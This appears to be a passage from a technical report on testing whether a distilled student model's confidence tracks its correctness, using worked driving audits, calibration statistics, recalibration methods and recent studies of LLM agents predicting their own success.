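Measures of unfamiliarity can detect when the student faces inputs outside the expert's experience, but they can't detect the expert's mistakes. In the linear example, disagreement depends only on which inputs the recordings contained, so it would be the same even if the expert had made the wrong choice in every recording. This is why the two-threshold rule lets the student brake for the plastic bag in the braking table.

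Cohen and colleagues' student wouldn't ask either, because every policy that fits the recordings brakes for bags. Their guarantee concerns events that would be unlikely if the expert acted, and this expert always brakes hard for bags. If the student did ask, the expert would tell it to brake, so $e_S$ and $e_H$ are equal in the inequality at the start of this section, and no amount of damage would make asking this expert worthwhile.

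ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate could in principle detect such an error, because it is based on results as well as the expert's choices. But if those results come from the simulator in which bags are solid, hard braking counts as a success, so the estimate needs results from real roads to detect the error.

Help has to come from a source that doesn't share the student's error. A person who has driven on real roads would know that a bag is harmless, and an expert trained in a different simulator might know it too. On a power grid, engineers can simulate an action before carrying it out, as de Jong and colleagues did, or use an optimiser like Zhang's. Either method can catch a mistake that the expert and student share, unless the simulation or the optimiser's model contains it too.

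If the student calls for help only when it is in doubt, a better helper won't help with the bag, because the student has no doubt about it. Engineers can have a person review some decisions at random, whatever the student's confidence. If the person reviews 1% of decisions and the car meets 500 bags, the chance of reviewing at least one is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99%. With only ten bags, it is about 10%, so finding a rare blind spot takes either many more random reviews or a deliberate search for such cases.

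## How can one test what a given student's confidence is worth?

Engineers can test a student's confidence by letting it act on its own, then comparing its decisions with the expert's choices and with what actually happened. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the event that the confidence should predict.
2. Let the student act alone, and record its confidence before anyone knows the outcome.
3. Score each decision against the expert's choice in the same situation, and separately against an outcome that the expert did not supply.
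4. Split the results by kind of situation.
5. Repeat the test under changed conditions.

### Choosing the event and collecting the runs

For an agent that works through a long task, the event could be that its next step is right or that the whole task succeeds. Calibrated confidence in the steps doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the task, so engineers who care about whole tasks have to score confidence against whole-task outcomes. Lin and colleagues show this with a task of two steps that each succeed half the time. A confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each step, and multiplying the two gives 0.25 for the task. But the task succeeds half the time if the steps always succeed or fail together, and it never succeeds if one step succeeds only when the other fails.

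Testers also have to decide what counts as the student's confidence. If the student doesn't state its confidence, they can sample several answers. Cao and colleagues drew eight answers to each mathematics problem, grouped the equivalent ones, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. They point out that this measures how consistent the answers are, not the probability the model gives the correct one.

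The test must use the student's own runs because, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes, a deployed student faces histories created by its own decisions. If the student normally hands over control when in doubt, engineers should turn that feature off for the test, or the record will lack the cases in which the student was least sure. Turning it off on the road could be dangerous, so that part of the test may have to be done in a simulator.

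Testing a student's confidence requires a measure of outcomes that doesn't share the expert's errors. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), the students operate a computer through typed commands, and the benchmark's own program checks the final state of the machine. For driving, a panel of people could review what happened after each decision.

### An audit of 1,000 decisions

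Suppose a student network trained to drive makes 1,000 decisions, each with 90% confidence. Engineers ask the expert what it would have done in each situation, and a panel judges whether the student's action was right.

| | Decisions | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action as the expert | 900 | 765 | 135 |
| Different action | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 785 | 215 |

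The student's confidence matches how often it agreed with the expert, 90% of the time, so it is calibrated for predicting what the expert would do. But the student was right only 78.5% of the time, which makes it overconfident about correctness by 11.5 points. If the decisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gap is about 9 to 14 points, so chance doesn't explain it.

Testing the student only against the expert would have counted the 135 errors they shared as successes. Agreement would still be 90% whether the expert was right in all of the 900 cases where they agreed or in none, so without the outcomes, we could not rule out any accuracy from 0% to 100% for the student.

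Suppose that in the 100 disagreements the expert was right 70 times, the student 20 times and neither 10 times. The expert's accuracy is then 83.5%. The two differ in only 10% of cases, so their accuracies can't be more than 10 points apart, and the student's must be between 73.5% and 93.5%. This narrower range still doesn't show where the shared errors are.

The same limit applies to formal guarantees that use the expert as the reference. For a small model, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* constructs sets of probability distributions that contain the large model's distribution with high probability. The guarantee still holds if the large model is confidently wrong.

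*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) compares confidence with accuracy on a set of algebra questions. The expert's mean confidence was 74.5%, but it got 44.7% right. A student trained on the expert's output probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% correct, a gap of about 21 points. Another student learned from a probe, a small network that reads the expert's internal activations. This student was 35.5% confident and 29.4% correct, a gap of about 6 points. The expert's activations evidently contained information about its likely errors that its output probabilities did not.

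### When the student is sure and the expert is wrong

To test whether the student's doubt indicates the expert's errors, engineers also need decisions in which the student was unsure. Suppose they add 200 decisions in which the student's confidence was 50%.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student sure (1,000 decisions) | 835 | 165 |
| Student unsure (200 decisions) | 140 | 60 |

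When the student was confident and the expert was right, the student was usually right too. The 70 exceptions are the student's own confident mistakes, which further training on the expert's choices could correct.

When the student was confident and the expert was wrong, the student repeated the expert's mistake 135 times. These shared mistakes are the place to look for blind spots. In 20 other such cases the student acted correctly, so departing from the expert is not always a failure.

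If the student was unsure and the expert was right, the student may have had too little training or lacked information the expert had. The doubt may also have been harmless, as with the broken-down van. The panel can check whether the doubt was harmless by judging the alternatives as well as the action taken.

In the remaining 60 cases, the student was unsure and the expert was wrong. The student's doubt was a useful warning, but asking this expert for help would have produced a wrong answer.

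In this example, the expert was wrong in 30% of the cases where the student was unsure and 16.5% of those where it was sure, so the student's doubt is some evidence of expert error. But the student was sure in 165 of the 225 cases where the expert was wrong, or 73%.

Even the difference between 30% and 16.5% doesn't prove that the student learned its doubt from the expert, because some situations are hard for any driver. Engineers can check by training another student without this expert and testing it on the same situations. If its doubt predicts the expert's errors equally well, the difficulty of the situations is enough to explain the difference. Cui and Pei's biomedical experiment showed that a model can track the expert's spread without training on its answers.

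### What an average can hide

Suppose 15 of the 1,000 confident decisions involved plastic bags, and the student wrongly braked hard in all of them. Without those 15, it would have been right in 785 of 985 decisions, or 79.7%, and its overconfidence gap would have been 10.3 points instead of 11.5. Always failing in this kind of situation therefore adds only 1.2 points to the overall gap, although the gap within those 15 decisions is 90 points.

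An average can also hide large errors in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues had a language model answer 300 questions by looking up articles and state, after every step, how likely it was to get the final answer right. Its mean confidence was 16.6 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high by the sixth. The calibration error over all steps together was 0.125, which does not show this change from underconfidence to overconfidence.

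They repeated the test with a stronger model, and ran two others on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps.

| Model and task | Overconfidence gap early in the run | Overconfidence gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −9.6 points | +28.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +24.5 points | +60.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | −11.7 points | +42.0 points |
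| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | +30.1 points | +83.2 points |

All four became much more overconfident late in a run, when a supervisor would most need a warning. One likely reason is that successful runs tend to finish early, so the runs still going near the end are mostly failures. A model that doesn't lower its confidence as the steps add up will be overconfident about those runs. These tests didn't compare students with their experts, so they don't show whether distillation makes the problem better or worse.

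Small groups often have large calibration errors by chance, so reporting the largest error of any group doesn't solve the problem. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model with the same group sizes as in the first question test. Its worst group's error was typically 2.2 times the overall error, compared with 2.3 times for the real model. But the signed gap clearly showed the change from underconfidence to overconfidence.

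### How few cases a rare situation supplies

The late gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on only 13 confidence statements. Its 95% interval runs from 33 to 84 points, so the model was clearly overconfident, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

The 15 plastic bags are similar. If the student was right about none of them, the 95% interval for its accuracy with bags is 0% to 22%, which is enough to reject a confidence of 90%.

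Showing that a rare situation is safe takes many more cases. If the student gets through ten foggy roundabouts without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 31%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, engineers need about 300 cases without a mistake.

These calculations assume independent cases, but fifteen decisions about the same bag on the same drive are closer to one case than to fifteen. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate their intervals by resampling whole runs instead of single steps.

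*ECOD* (2026), a training method for agents, has to estimate success rates from a few runs of each task. It starts from the assumption that every success rate is equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimate is then

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Four successes in four runs give 0.83 instead of 1. This avoids claiming certainty from four runs, but it doesn't replace the missing data.

Engineers can also stage rare situations, for instance by releasing plastic bags on a test track. They should report those results separately, because adding 100 staged bags to the 1,000 decisions would make the average depend on how many bags they chose to release.

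### Repeating the test under changed conditions

A student's confidence may match its accuracy in one city or season but not another, so a single test covers only the conditions tested. Further training can also change the result. Zhang and colleagues trained a student with SDFT on tool use and then on science. On science questions, the chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.230, compared with 0.387 after training on science alone. With their remedy, which trains the student on its own success rate, the figure was higher after both stages (0.662) than after science alone (0.599). The effect of earlier training is therefore hard to predict without testing.

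*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares three students that differed only in the source of their confidence targets: a probe of the original model's internal activations, how often the model repeated its answer, or the confidence the model stated. Each student's confidence followed the source it had trained on, even outside the training subject. This suggests checking in new settings whether that source still matches the student's accuracy, because the student can keep following it when it does not.

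In each setting, it also helps to compare the student's confidence with a simple rule. Lin and colleagues used a rule that predicted success from the number of steps taken so far. On the household tasks, the rule's AUROC was 0.755 with Qwen and 0.768 with Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for the models' stated confidence. Llama's 0.293 is below 0.5, which means its confidence tended to be higher when it failed. On the questions, Qwen's stated confidence did slightly better than the step count (0.591 versus 0.562), although the difference could be due to chance.

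The simple rule may use only information available during the run. When Lin and colleagues also gave it the final number of steps, its AUROC on the questions rose to 0.645. But nobody knows that number until the run ends, and very long runs usually fail.

### What recalibration can repair

If a student is overconfident, engineers can adjust its confidence using outcomes they kept out of training. The simplest method divides all its scores by one temperature. For two actions with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, the ratio of their probabilities becomes

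$$\frac{q_1}{q_2} = \exp\left(\frac{z_1 - z_2}{T}\right)$$

Suppose each decision in the audit is between two actions. A confidence of 90% then corresponds to a score difference of 2.2, and dividing that difference by a temperature of 1.7 lowers the confidence to 78.5%. This removes the student's average overconfidence about being correct. But the student still matches the expert 90% of the time, so its confidence is now 11.5 points too low as a forecast of the expert's choice.

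The action with the higher score keeps the higher probability at any positive temperature, so if the student always takes its most probable action, it makes the same 215 mistakes as before. It still brakes for every plastic bag, but with 78.5% confidence instead of 90%.

Dividing the student's scores by a temperature can change which of two situations it is more confident in. Suppose its scores are 14, 12.4 and 0 in one situation and 2.8, 0 and 0 in another. Its confidence is 83% in the first and 89% in the second, but at a temperature of 2 these become 69% and 67%. So recalibration may change which decisions the student hands over, but it doesn't provide an alternative action.

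More flexible methods also have limits. Isotonic regression replaces each confidence with a success rate estimated from past outcomes, so that a higher confidence never gets a lower success rate. In Lin and colleagues' first question test, it reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028, but the overconfidence late in the runs hardly changed.

Recalibration reduced Llama's calibration error on the household tasks almost to zero by making its confidence nearly constant. Averaged over all steps, the chance of success was 11%, and stating 11% every time would have given the same Brier score, 0.098. The recalibrated confidence was right on average but useless for deciding which runs to check.

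Recalibrating separately for each kind of situation could correct the student's confidence in situations with plastic bags, but engineers would need outcomes from enough of those situations and would already have to know that bags need their own group. More data doesn't remove the other limit. In the question test, 25 runs with known outcomes were usually enough to improve calibration, but even 200 did not make the recalibrated confidence better at distinguishing successful runs from failures.

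### What researchers have tested so far

Nobody seems to have carried out the whole test on a distilled language-model agent. Lin and colleagues' 2026 survey classified 120 papers found by searches up to 9 July. None tested whether confidence in whole-task success was calibrated on the student's own runs. A further search found related work only on single turns. Lin and colleagues caution that this may not hold beyond the papers they found.

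The missing quantity, called the calibration-transfer gap, is the largest error that a confidence estimate calibrated on the expert's runs makes on the student's runs. The gap can arise because the student is less capable than the expert, or because it reaches states that never occurred in the expert's runs. On-policy distillation trains the student on such states and might reduce the gap, but the survey found no test of this.

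Newer papers include parts of the missing test. *State-OPD* (2026) distils agents for long tasks and measures how often they succeed when acting alone. *ECOD* estimates the success rates of expert and student on the same tasks, but uses them to set how strongly the student learns from the expert.

Other work tests confidence in whole tasks without comparing a student with its expert. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), token probabilities predicted an agent's success least well. Methods that read the agent's internal activations gave the best ranking and the best Brier score in all nine combinations of model and task. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether a separate program that predicts an agent's success stays calibrated when applied to a different agent, a change similar to replacing an expert with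 its student.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents for accurate predictions of their own success. In a text-based game, this raised the AUROC for telling successful from failed attempts at the same task by 0.265 at the first step. The improvement averaged only 0.07 over the first three steps and disappeared over the full run.

For the missing test, engineers need completed runs by the student, its confidence at fixed points in each run, and a record of whether the task succeeded. Nobody has to judge individual steps. To find out how much of the error came from distillation, they would also need the same records for the expert.
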